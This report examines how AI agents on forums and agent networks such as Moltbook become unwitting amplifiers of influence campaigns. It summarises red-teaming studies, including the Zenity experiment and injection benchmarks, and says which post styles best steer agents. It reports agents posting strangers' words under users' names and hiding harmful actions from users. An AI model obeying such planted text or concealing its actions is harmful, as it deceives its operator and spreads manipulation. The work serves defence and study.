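# Autonomous AI agents as unwitting amplifiers of coordinated manipulation campaigns

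## Agents that read and post, and what a manipulation campaign wants from them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read pages, post, vote or send messages over many steps without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and is responsible for it. These agents spread in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for always-on personal agents. Moltbook, a Reddit-style network whose members are agents, opened that January. An agent with an account on such a site, or on an ordinary forum, often runs with nobody watching as it reads what strangers have written and writes posts that other strangers will read.

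A coordinated manipulation campaign, or influence operation, is an organised effort that hides who is behind it, or how many they are, to change what people believe or do. Its organisers have usually had to create or buy the accounts that carry their message. They can also put posts, comments, pages or metadata where agents that other people run for honest purposes are likely to read them, and some of these agents may then repeat the message under their own names. Material placed for this purpose is planted content. An agent that spreads or endorses a campaign's message without its operator or user intending it is an unwitting amplifier.

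### The agent loop

Suppose a woman in a small town sets up a personal agent with an account on a regional forum. She asks it to check the forum every half hour, tell her about anything that concerns her street or shop, and answer other members' questions where it can.

A timer starts each run whether or not anyone has asked for anything, which is why engineers call this kind of scheduled background run a heartbeat. The software around the model combines the operator's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the notes from earlier runs into one text. The model processes this text and writes a request to fetch the newest posts. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the posts to the text. The model then processes the longer text, usually writing out some reasoning, and produces a next step, which may be to open a thread, vote, reply or stop. If it writes a reply,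 the program publishes it under the agent's name. Before the run ends, the model may also write a note to a file, for example that the council will vote on the water contract in March, and the program loads that note into the next run.

In the agent loop, an agent reads, reasons, calls a tool and stores a note. Researchers who simulate social media build their artificial users in much the same way. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) gave each artificial user a persona, a memory of past interactions and a policy for choosing actions, and showed it a selection of other users' posts at every step.

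Through the stored note, a false claim the agent read on a forum on Monday can shape its reply on Thursday, after the original post is gone. The agent runs forty-eight times a day, so the operator is unlikely to check every run.

An agent's language model takes in the operator's instructions, the saved notes and a stranger's post as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and computes the next token from the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the operator's words precedence over text that a tool has returned. The training helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do so. Standard language models lack the separate channels for commands and data that database software can use to ensure that a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains.

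An agent that never followed strangers' instructions would still be influenced by their claims, because it reads the forum to take account of what people post there. If twenty members write that a bridge is closed, a useful agent tells its operator that it is closed.

### What campaigns are short of

Manipulation campaigns can now produce text easily, but reaching real readers is much harder. Every covert network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form, from profile pictures to automated production of text, images and video. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one operation, which investigators traced to a French advertising agency, that used Anthropic's model Claude to write for about 70 invented news sites. The operation published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages and had more than 250 fake accounts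 on X to comment on them, yet most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers. Most of the content in the nine operations that Anthropic described also drew little visible response, and the widest genuine reach came where state media distributed the material. The weak response is partly due to early discovery, since Anthropic shut several operations down before they could build an audience. But OpenAI also found little genuine engagement with a network with Chinese traits that was already live. Often the only accounts that replied to its posts or reposted them belonged to the operators themselves. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in an interview that Michigan Public (2024) carried that AI helps with volume and translation, but not with getting a message to people in a way that seems credible.

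A campaign also has to look like many people who do not know one another. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, explains that groups can judge better than experts, but only when their members judge independently. Readers who take a hundred coordinated accounts for a hundred separate judgments will give the message more weight than its single source deserves. Keeping up this appearance takes a lot of work. Investigators noticed when, on 11 September 2025, the French agency's supposedly unrelated newsrooms published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

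Campaigns also want credibility, and some try to manufacture it. A Russian operation built up a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", with a street address in Israel, a list of famous experts and an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. The typical social media post promoting the institute got few views. Other campaigns borrow credibility from real people and news outlets. Meta describes a Russian network that promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy, and an Iranian one whose fake American personas tagged real journalists and politicians in the hope of a joint post.

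A genuine account that repeats the message is therefore more useful to a campaign than another fake one. The woman's agent has its own posting history, its own connections on the forum and an operator who has never heard of the campaign. Meta finds covert networks mainly through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, but here there is no common control to detect. If the platform deletes every account the campaign owns, the agent's reply stays up. Other members may already follow the agent, and they will count its view as one more independent voice. However, the campaign cannot control the wording of the reply, and the agent may well argue against the message. This reasoning is based on how campaigns fail and how platforms catch them, and it does not establish how often campaigns benefit from using agents this way.

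### Run, hijacked or persuaded

An agent may serve a campaign because the campaign runs it. The operators write its instructions, choose its persona and open its accounts, and it posts propaganda as instructed. However autonomous it is, such an agent is a tool of the campaign rather than an unwitting amplifier.

An agent is hijacked when it reads a post containing text that it treats as an instruction, for instance to recommend a certain page in its next reply, and obeys it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction comes from a third party rather than the user. The woman asked her agent to answer questions about the town, but for one run it follows a stranger's instructions instead.

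A persuaded agent still follows its operator's instructions. For example, an operator tells her agent to keep up with the water contract and answer questions about it. Over a week, the agent reads thirty posts saying that the current supplier has failed a safety test. The posts appear to come from thirty residents, but one person wrote them all, and none contains a command. The agent stores the claim as a fact and repeats it when a newcomer asks about the supplier. The posts created a false consensus, an appearance of wide agreement produced by accounts under common control.

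Hijacking and persuasion are not always easy to tell apart. A post claiming that all responsible agents on the forum have endorsed a petition is worded as a statement of fact, but if it works, it works as a request. The distinction still matters because a filter that removes every outside command from what the agent reads would protect the woman's agent from hijacking but would not block the posts from the thirty false residents.

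### Campaigns that run their own agents

Someone has to plant the content that hijacks or persuades agents, and by late 2026 there was public evidence that campaigns had their own agents for this work. Writing in *The New York Times* on 18 September, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that both countries, and groups in Israel, had built agents on freely downloadable Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this. US officials and security researchers told the reporters that the campaigns were crude, but among the first in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage.

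Investigators traced the Iranian and Chinese efforts to state-backed groups and two Israeli ones to private companies. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and attacks on the Republican Party, and gathered nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of the year. Meta's report describes what looks like the same network, with 35 accounts, about 79,400 followers, and invented Americans in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. However, Meta says only that some of the content was AI-generated. The claim that agents ran the accounts comes from the newspaper's sources. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) reports that officials gave little detail about the Chinese campaign beyond saying that it used the same basic approach.

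Accounts of the Israeli firm IntelEye also differ. Officials described thousands of accounts commenting on Israel's coming election, some for Prime Minister Netanyahu and some against him. Co-founder Maor Sellek told the *Times* that the firm had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, that the purpose was defensive research, and that the comments had not raised engagement much. The Jerusalem Post (2026) gives his version. A separate Israeli influence-for-hire network in Meta's report had 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Some automatically generated comments to match posts by the network's main accounts, an arrangement its operators called "Mother-Child". The newest case dates from late November, when Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) summarised Vanderbilt University research on AI-generated personas that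 China allegedly deployed before the vote.

Orlando and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern California (USC), tested how much human direction such agents need once somebody has given them a goal. They simulated a network like X with 50 agents, all running on the model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign operators with orders to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that nobody else knew. The other forty played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts from 2020; twenty leaned towards the campaign's views and twenty against. The researchers ran the simulation for 50 rounds, three times at each of three levels of coordination. At the lowest level, the campaign agents knew only their goal. At the next, they also knew who their teammates were. At the highest, they also met every five rounds to review what had worked, and received a ranked list of strategies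 drawn from their own proposals.

| Average over three runs | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of all original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

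Agents given only a list of their teammates supported each other nearly as much as agents that planned together. They noticed which posts their teammates had already boosted and boosted them again. When agents coordinated better, ordinary users re-shared their posts more but didn't comment more, and the audience was no more varied. In a university news article, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, Ballon (2026) reports that the team later got consistent results with up to 500 agents, but gives no figures.

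The simulation's forty ordinary users were stand-ins for people rather than honest agents that a campaign had steered. Their prompts told them to play a social media user with a given background, none had an operator to serve, and a random draw partly determined when they acted. Over 80 per cent of the sympathetic ones took up the hashtag after no more than ten exposures, but this could mean only that they re-shared a post containing it, which Orlando and colleagues decline to equate with endorsement. The simulation is good evidence that a small team could fill a forum with mutually supporting posts with little labour. Neither it nor the campaigns of 2026 shows what the woman's agent would do on reading those posts.

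Schroeder and colleagues describe where this could lead: a "malicious AI swarm" of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common aim while varying tone and content, adapt to reactions, need little human oversight and work across platforms. They worry that a swarm could fabricate agreement in many communities at once without the repetitiveness that made older bots easy to spot. They say the harm to democracy would depend on how platforms and institutions respond, and they note that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The swarms they describe target human opinion, but one of their examples concerns machine readers. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that crawlers gathering training data for language models will collect them. Influencing a future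 model through its training data takes longer than reaching an agent on its next half-hourly check, but the example suggests that some campaigns already write for machines.

### From exposure to spread

Planted content can turn the woman's agent into an amplifier only if three things happen in order. First, the forum's ranking, a search or a notification must bring the post into the text that the model processes. Second, the post must change what the agent does, such as how it votes or replies, or what it believes, meaning only the claims it stores in its notes or gives as true when someone asks. Third, the change must become public. An agent that stores a falsehood and mentions it only to its operator has misled one person, which is of little use to the campaign.

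The probabilities of these steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in ten sees a post, one in ten of those changes its view, and one in ten of those says so on the forum. Then only one agent in a thousand repeats the campaign's message. Laboratory experiments that hand the planted text directly to an agent and count how often it complies set the chance of exposure to one, so their results can overstate how often a campaign would succeed on a forum. Spread can make up for a low success rate, because the agent's reply is itself a post on a forum that other agents read every half hour. If each such reply leads on average to more than one further reply with the same message, one success in a thousand may be enough for the campaign.

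## How planted content reaches agents

Each time the woman's agent checks her forum, it sees only the posts that a single request returns, perhaps the fifteen newest. Whether a campaign's post is among them depends on which list the agent requests, how the site orders it and how often the agent checks. Moltbook is the easiest place to study this because its default instructions to agents are public and researchers have collected millions of its posts.

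### How a Moltbook agent comes to read a post

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Two days later, the programmer Simon Willison explained how an agent joins in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). The owner sends the agent a link to a text file on the site. The file is a "skill", OpenClaw's name for a package of written instructions that extends what an agent can do. It covers registering, reading, posting and creating topical forums called submolts. The agent signs up and sends back a link, and the owner confirms ownership with a public post on X.

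The same file has the agent add a periodic task, which is to fetch another file from Moltbook every four hours or more and follow it. Willison noted that this leaves every agent at the mercy of whoever controls the site. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, which describes a field experiment from the site's early weeks, gives a shorter default of thirty minutes. The owner decides only once, when she lets the agent join, and the heartbeat then repeats the fetch automatically.

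The heartbeat file contains three requests for posts. One returns the 15 newest posts from the submolts and agents that the agent follows, another returns the 15 newest on the whole site, and the last returns the ten that Moltbook ranks as "hot". The two lists of new posts were almost identical in practice, because every new agent started out following the largest submolts, and one of these, "general", produced most of the activity. The default submolts had more than 100,000 subscribers each, while most others had between a handful and about 1,300. Anyone who wanted readers had to post in "general" and compete with everyone else posting there.

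Cryptocurrency spam was arriving on the site every few seconds, and Zenity's researchers found that an ordinary post dropped out of the newest 15 in less than a minute, though elsewhere in the same write-up they put the window at five to ten minutes. An agent that requests the newest posts every 30 minutes has about one chance in 30 of receiving a post that stays on the list for one minute, and one chance in three of receiving a post that lasts ten minutes. For an agent that checks every four hours, the chance of receiving the one-minute post falls to one in 240. A campaign can improve these odds by posting more often, within any limits the site sets, but each extra post also pushes someone else's off the list.

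New posts matter because Moltbook's agents seldom find each other any other way. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of the site's first fourteen days, found that 85.9 per cent of first contacts between agents came through a new post, rather than a mention, a direct message or a popular thread. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, describes a comment network in which most remarks go unanswered. A message deep in a long exchange of replies would therefore reach few agents.

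Hot lists normally weigh votes against age so that old posts sink, but some posts had held leading positions on Moltbook's hot list for more than 17 days. Agents fetched these posts again on each run, so a post could reach the same agents dozens of times. The agents often commented again too, which Zenity's researchers think explains why single posts had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. Upvotes did not build up in the same way, because a second vote from the same agent cancels its first. The researchers estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to break into the top ten.

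Some accounts tried to get votes from the agents themselves. *Risk Assessment Report* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) examined posts from the Moltbook Observatory, the researchers' running archive of the site's public activity. Of 19,802 posts from the first four days, 506, or 2.6 per cent, contained embedded instructions for any agent that read them. The most prolific account, "thehackerman", had published 60 such posts, nearly all duplicates, which asked for upvotes and a follow. An agent that upvotes such a post makes it a little more visible to other agents.

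Other posts got attention without hidden instructions. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes one that opened with a claim that it was popular and then attracted votes from other agents, although some agents replied and explained the trick. Another author posted an emotional story about an abusive owner, apparently to draw agents towards threads with instructions for moving cryptocurrency. The researchers could not confirm that any of these attacks had worked.

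### Moltbook after the first weeks

Moltbook's early security was poor. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that an open database allowed outsiders to post as any agent. The site went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February and cancelled every agent's login. Soon afterwards, it tried to keep people from posting by introducing a puzzle that language models solve more easily than people. A person can get round this by having a model solve it.

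Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's AI research unit. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that the Meta executive Vishal Shah told staff the attraction was a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Since the spring, Meta has therefore been responsible for a site whose users are agents, as well as for finding influence operations on its older platforms.

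Moltbook is still running, but the number of agents that write there has almost stopped growing. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) reports that the Observatory's archive held posts or comments from 179,062 agents by 6 May. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) counts 181,585 up to 15 June in a separate collection. An October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Moltbook's counter showed almost 2.9 million registered agents in June, so the great majority had never written anything.

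Agents that come back would matter most to a campaign. Lai and colleagues identified 30,076 agents that wrote at a steady pace, with at least ten posts or comments and no more than one gap longer than a week. This may undercount the audience, since agents that only read leave no trace in public data. Rival forums for agents have also appeared. Human visitors to one of them, which Rheingold (2026) shared in August, can read on its front page that nothing stops them from posting by hand.

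### What is in the feeds

The main studies of manipulative content on Moltbook all date from its first five weeks and looked for different things. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used a program to match posts and comments against patterns typical of attacks. *When Agents Talk* (2026), by the research firm 10a Labs, used a language model to sort every post by type of harm. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, New York University, 2026) used a language model to find political propaganda.

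| Study | Period in 2026 | Material | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 28–31 January | 19,802 posts | Instructions aimed at agents: 2.6% of posts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 137,485 posts, 345,580 comments | Attacks: 15,915 in posts and comments |
| 10a Labs | 28 January–13 February | 228,684 posts | Harmful content: 18.28% of posts |
| Jose and colleagues | Up to 5 March | 673,127 posts, 879,606 comments | Political propaganda: 1.0% of posts |

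The 10a Labs figure is by far the largest, and most of it comes from posts labelled manipulative. The classifier labelled 12.88 per cent of posts manipulative, 3.7 per cent toxic and 1.48 per cent malicious. "Manipulative" meant covert pressure, false authority or false urgency intended to steer beliefs or behaviour, which is close to what an influence campaign would plant. If the figure is right, a typical batch of 15 new posts contained about two manipulative ones.

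The least reliable figure in the 10a Labs study is for the category that included anti-human rhetoric and extravagant flattery. When experts checked about 400 posts by hand, they disagreed with the classifier most often over this category. 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad, and much of this content on Moltbook was probably role play. The malicious category is more reliable because a security expert reviewed the posts the classifier had flagged. Its 3,378 posts included scams, attempts to steal passwords and access keys, and instructions to install untrusted software. Many appeared in ordinary technical discussions, where an agent looking for practical advice would be likely to read them.

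A few accounts could also briefly take over the feed. On 31 January, thehackerman and a second account, Hackerclaw, together published 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. 10a Labs thinks one person controlled both. During that minute, an agent requesting the newest 15 posts would have received almost nothing else. The two accounts' output equals about a sixth of all the posts that the classifier flagged over seventeen days, so the 18.28 per cent partly reflects their posts that afternoon. This happened before Moltbook introduced its puzzle for new posts. 10a Labs did not try to measure whether reading this material changed any agent's behaviour.

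Jose and colleagues used a narrower definition and checked it more carefully. They counted a post as political propaganda only if it was about public affairs and used rhetorical techniques in a deliberate attempt to shape a collective attitude. Two experts independently labelled 800 posts. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.64 to 0.71, about as high as their agreement with each other. By this definition, 7,012 posts were political propaganda, making up 1 per cent of all posts but 42 per cent of political posts.

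About 98.5 per cent of the agents in the data posted no political propaganda, while ten agents produced 24 per cent of it and fifty produced 49 per cent. More than half of it appeared in "general", the submolt that new agents follow by default, where it made up 0.9 per cent of posts. An agent that fetched 15 new posts from "general" every half hour would see six or seven pieces of political propaganda a day if they were spread evenly. The share was much higher in some small submolts, such as one about the 2026 elections, where it was 82 per cent.

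Agents did little to pass this material on. Posts of political propaganda drew about eight comments on average, compared with seven for ordinary posts. Of the comments on propaganda posts, 69 per cent were neither political nor propaganda, and only 6.6 per cent were political propaganda. That is about three times the share under ordinary posts, but this could be because politically minded agents choose political threads. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found a similar pattern for tone in almost 2.9 million posts. Negative posts drew many more replies than others, but most of the replies were neutral. Counting replies would therefore overestimate how much agreement a campaign had won.

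The percentages that Zhang and colleagues report show how often people tried each method of attack, not how often it worked. Social engineering, meaning manipulation by argument or appeal instead of technical means, made up 31.9 per cent of attacks and prompt injection 3.7 per cent, from which they conclude that social engineering "far outperforms" injection. The percentages also depend on how the attacks are categorised. Another 61.5 per cent were "API injection", which generally means ready-made commands for the site's interface that the author hopes a reading agent will run. These commands are instructions planted in content, so they are also prompt injection as defined here. Counted that way, injection was about twice as common as social engineering.

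The researchers also found that attack posts had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts, and roughly twice as many comments. But four posts, all urging agents to free themselves or turn on humans, had scores between 585,886 and 730,718. Based on the study's totals, these four received more than half of all the points given to attack posts, and without them the average would be below 140, possibly far below. The scores are doubtful, since the data contained only 27,269 agents, and a post on the site had described a flaw in the voting system and included code to exploit it. High scores bring a post to more agents, whoever cast the votes, but they are weak evidence that agents liked it.

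Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9 per cent of the responses to attack posts as compliant and 7.5 per cent as defensive, such as warnings to other agents. In 17 per cent, the agent discussed the post as an interesting philosophical question. Such comments may help keep the thread visible even though they don't endorse the post.

### Who is behind the accounts

We could learn little about honest agents from these studies if most of Moltbook's accounts were people posing as agents, and researchers disagree about how many were. The strongest evidence for human control comes from the exposed database, where security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed. Li traced 32 per cent of all comments to four accounts, which acted within a second of each other; after the platform intervened, their share fell to 0.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues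 found shared naming patterns, matching schedules or duplicated text in 13.7 per cent of agents, and one operation had posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 names.

Li also tried to separate autonomous agents from human-directed ones by their timing. An agent that posts on a heartbeat should do so at regular intervals, which an owner who steps in will disrupt. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average length. It is near zero when posts are evenly spaced and rises as the timing becomes more erratic. Li classed the 15.3 per cent of accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

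The February shutdown let Li test whether accounts with irregular timing had owners who directed them closely. Owners had to log their agents in again by hand, and Li expected the more attentive ones to do so first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This supports the idea that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but Li's other checks, which used the wording of posts and the owners' profiles on X, showed no link with timing.

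The method probably misses many autonomous agents. Moltbook's heartbeat file suggests that agents post only when they have something to share, so an agent may run on schedule but rarely post. If it posts on each run with probability *p*, regardless of what it did before, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posted on one run in ten would score 0.95 with no human involved, and a night-time pause or a crashed computer could push its score above 1.0. Only an agent that posted on more than three runs in four would fall below Li's threshold of 0.5. The 15.3 per cent is better read as the share of agents that post at the most regular intervals.

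An agent can be both autonomous and human-influenced. All eleven owners whom Lai and colleagues interviewed had configured their agents themselves and given them guidance or source material, but the agents wrote their posts between those interventions. Only an agent whose model reads the feed and chooses a reply can be an unwitting amplifier of an influence campaign. Accounts that publish text somebody has dictated make the potential audience look larger than it is, and when one of them repeats a campaign's message, nobody has been influenced. These accounts can still plant content, and 10a Labs points out that a malicious post is just as dangerous to its readers when a person wrote it.

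### The Zenity experiment

The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* names Stav Cohen and Joao Donato as the Zenity researchers who wanted to know how many live agents Moltbook had and whether outsiders could steer them. They went beyond counting posts and tried to make other people's agents act by putting a link to their own website into Moltbook posts. The linked page only recorded who visited, including each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

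The researchers' first post, which was handwritten and resembled a prompt injection, got five upvotes, a few comments and some visits before newer posts buried it. A reworded version got no votes or comments. The researchers couldn't tell whether the wording had failed or too few agents had been reading at the time, so they switched to a controlled experiment. They saved copies of Moltbook's list of new posts, replaced one post in each with a test version, and had their own agents read the copies. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus models. For each version, the team recorded whether the agents ignored it, voted for it, commented or opened the link.

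The agents largely ignored plain prompt injections. They skipped posts that looked like spam or pushed hard for engagement, and sometimes downvoted them. Posts in languages other than English also did worse. Posts that told a story, such as a first-person account of an investigation into how agents connect with each other, did much better, especially if they ended with an open question. So did posts about heartbeats, skills and other parts of an agent's own set-up, possibly because the agents' instructions already contained the same words. Zenity describes these patterns as consistent but gives no success rates, so the size of the differences is unknown.

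For the live campaign, the team generated varied posts in the successful style, all promoting an invented project to help agents coordinate. It published them from several accounts, mainly in "general", and used the accounts to vote for each other's posts. One post that Zenity gives as an example received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the team's own accounts, and 19 comments from other agents. In less than a week, the website recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States had the most addresses, 468, followed by Germany with 72. Other agents also began to publish their own versions of the posts, which is one way a message might spread from agent to agent.

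Zenity describes the result as more than 1,000 manipulated agents, but that figure counts IP addresses. An agent on a home connection can change address during the week, and several agents on one server can share an address. People and search engine crawlers can also read Moltbook, and Zenity doesn't explain how it excluded their visits. A safer estimate is the "hundreds" of active agents that Zenity mentions in its conclusion, where it also calls the network relatively small.

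The visits also cannot be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents saw the posts. The 1,000 addresses could represent most of those agents or a small fraction. The team did not publish a dull post with the same link for comparison, which would have shown how many visits the persuasive style added. Zenity sells security for AI agents and benefits when people worry about them, but it disclosed its own votes and reported a much smaller audience than Moltbook advertised.

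The experiment remains the best field evidence that planted posts reach strangers' agents and cause some of them to act, but those agents only opened a link. An agent might do that to gather information or check a claim before replying, which a sensible owner might want. A campaign needs agents to vote for its message or repeat it. The votes and comments from other accounts are closer to this, but Zenity gives totals for only one post, and people may have been behind some of those accounts. The republished versions are the closest, but Zenity gives only a few examples and doesn't say how many there were.

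## Instructions hidden in content: prompt injection and what red-teaming has measured

The most direct way for a campaign to use an agent that reads its posts is to plant an order in one of them. If the agent obeys, the campaign can dictate the agent's exact words, which it can't do through persuasion. Researchers have studied this kind of attack, called prompt injection, mostly by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. They have good figures for how often agents follow planted orders, but most of those orders were to steal data, run code or spend money.

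### How a comment becomes a command

Suppose a stranger replies to a thread about the water contract on the woman's forum and addresses part of the reply to any AI agent that reads it. At the next heartbeat, the program around the model fetches the thread and turns it into the model's input. What this input includes depends on how the agent views pages. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between agents that read a page's underlying structure, agents that extract the words from a screenshot, and agents that do both. An agent that reads the structure may receive text that human visitors never notice, such as image descriptions, metadata fields and passages in invisible type. An agent that uses screenshots also picks up words inside pictures.

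The model processes the stranger's words and its operator's instructions as one sequence of text, so the stranger's words can change which step it is likely to take next. If their influence is strong enough, the model writes a request to publish whatever the stranger wanted, and the program publishes it using the agent's login. The request looks the same whoever prompted it, so the program has no obvious basis for rejecting it. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this agent hijacking.

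The woman cannot solve the problem by telling her agent to ignore all requests from strangers, because she wants it to answer other members' questions, which are requests. Web pages also contain many instructions that an agent should follow, such as forum rules and notices that a thread has moved. Shapira and colleagues took advantage of this by wording their planted text as help with the agent's task rather than as an order to abandon it. An instruction to keep an eye on a forum is very open-ended, and they found the technique especially effective when the user's request was open-ended, because the agent then had to work out the steps itself and the planted text could supply one.

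A campaign can also easily plant an instruction in a forum comment. It needs an account and a few minutes, but no access to the agent or to the forum's software. By comparison, an advertisement costs money, an email needs an address, and a malicious tool works only after an operator installs it. A comment stays up, and every agent that fetches the thread reads it. If they all ignore it, the campaign can try another. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which Comet, Perplexity's commercial browser, followed instructions hidden in Reddit posts.

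### Agents that posted a stranger's words

Shapira and colleagues built a website about European cities where visitors could leave comments. In the comments, they planted instructions meant to cause nine kinds of harm, from switching on the user's camera to crashing the agent. They then asked four commercial and open-source agents to do ordinary jobs, such as summarising a page.

Two of their demonstrations come close to what someone running a campaign would want. Do Browser, which runs in the user's own browser, published a confession to theft on a Twitter test account. OpenAI's Operator, which ran in a remote browser, posted an embarrassing comment under the user's name. Operator normally asked for approval before submitting anything. The researchers found it much harder to make it post a comment unless the user had said that they would be away and that Operator should handle the whole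 job, which are the conditions an agent on a heartbeat always works under.

The researchers also ran one of the agents, Browser Use, 20 times for each combination of attack and model. Attacks meant to make it post on social media or steal files succeeded 80 to 100 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are the highest rates anyone has reported for posting, but the researchers sometimes reworded the harder attacks to suit each model, and both models are now at least about two years old. With only 20 trials, a measured rate of 80 per cent is also compatible with a true rate of about 58 to 92 per cent.

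### Larger tests

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted under the rules of the test. These rules vary widely, so a rate means little without them.

A large body of data comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI laboratories and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families released in the second half of 2025. In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was doing an ordinary task, such as checking email, and the participant could insert text in one place. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent carry out a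 harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final answer to the user.

Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2 per cent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, which exclude four pilot scenarios.

Because of the concealment rule, these rates understate how often attacks would succeed against an agent that nobody is watching. When Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its final answer met the concealment criteria only 23.7 per cent of the time. Dividing the 0.5 per cent attack success rate by 0.237 suggests that it carried out the action in about 2 per cent of attempts. The woman doesn't read a report on every half-hourly run, so an attack on her agent could succeed even if the agent's final answer didn't conceal it.

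Other rules made attacks easier than they would be on a forum. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their extra safety filters and ran most of the models without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

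Automated attackers have achieved higher rates. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and built an AI attacker that revised its attacks until they worked on a stand-in agent. They had 3,876 attack tasks after human review. When the attack came from a third party, agents built with Google's development kit failed 55.7 per cent of the time, and Claude Code, the most resistant framework, failed more than 25 per cent of the time. The models behind these agents included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so old models do not explain the result. However, the test used only attacks that had already worked on the stand-in agent.

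The figure for Google's kit also combines several ways of attacking an agent. Chen and colleagues found that content planted in the agent's surroundings, such as a message or web page, worked less often than malicious text in a tool's description or in a skill. They suggest that agents treat their surroundings as external and trust their own tools more. A forum comment is part of the surroundings, so the combined rate probably overstates how often a comment would work. On the other hand, agents were more vulnerable in email, messaging and calendar services than in payment and shopping services, and a forum is more like a messaging service than a payment service.

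In one DTap attack, the attacker posted a malicious link in a public Slack channel, then sent the agent's user a private message, apparently from a colleague, that made the link look legitimate. A campaign with hundreds of accounts could easily do something similar. The Arena couldn't measure attacks like this because its participants controlled only one piece of text.

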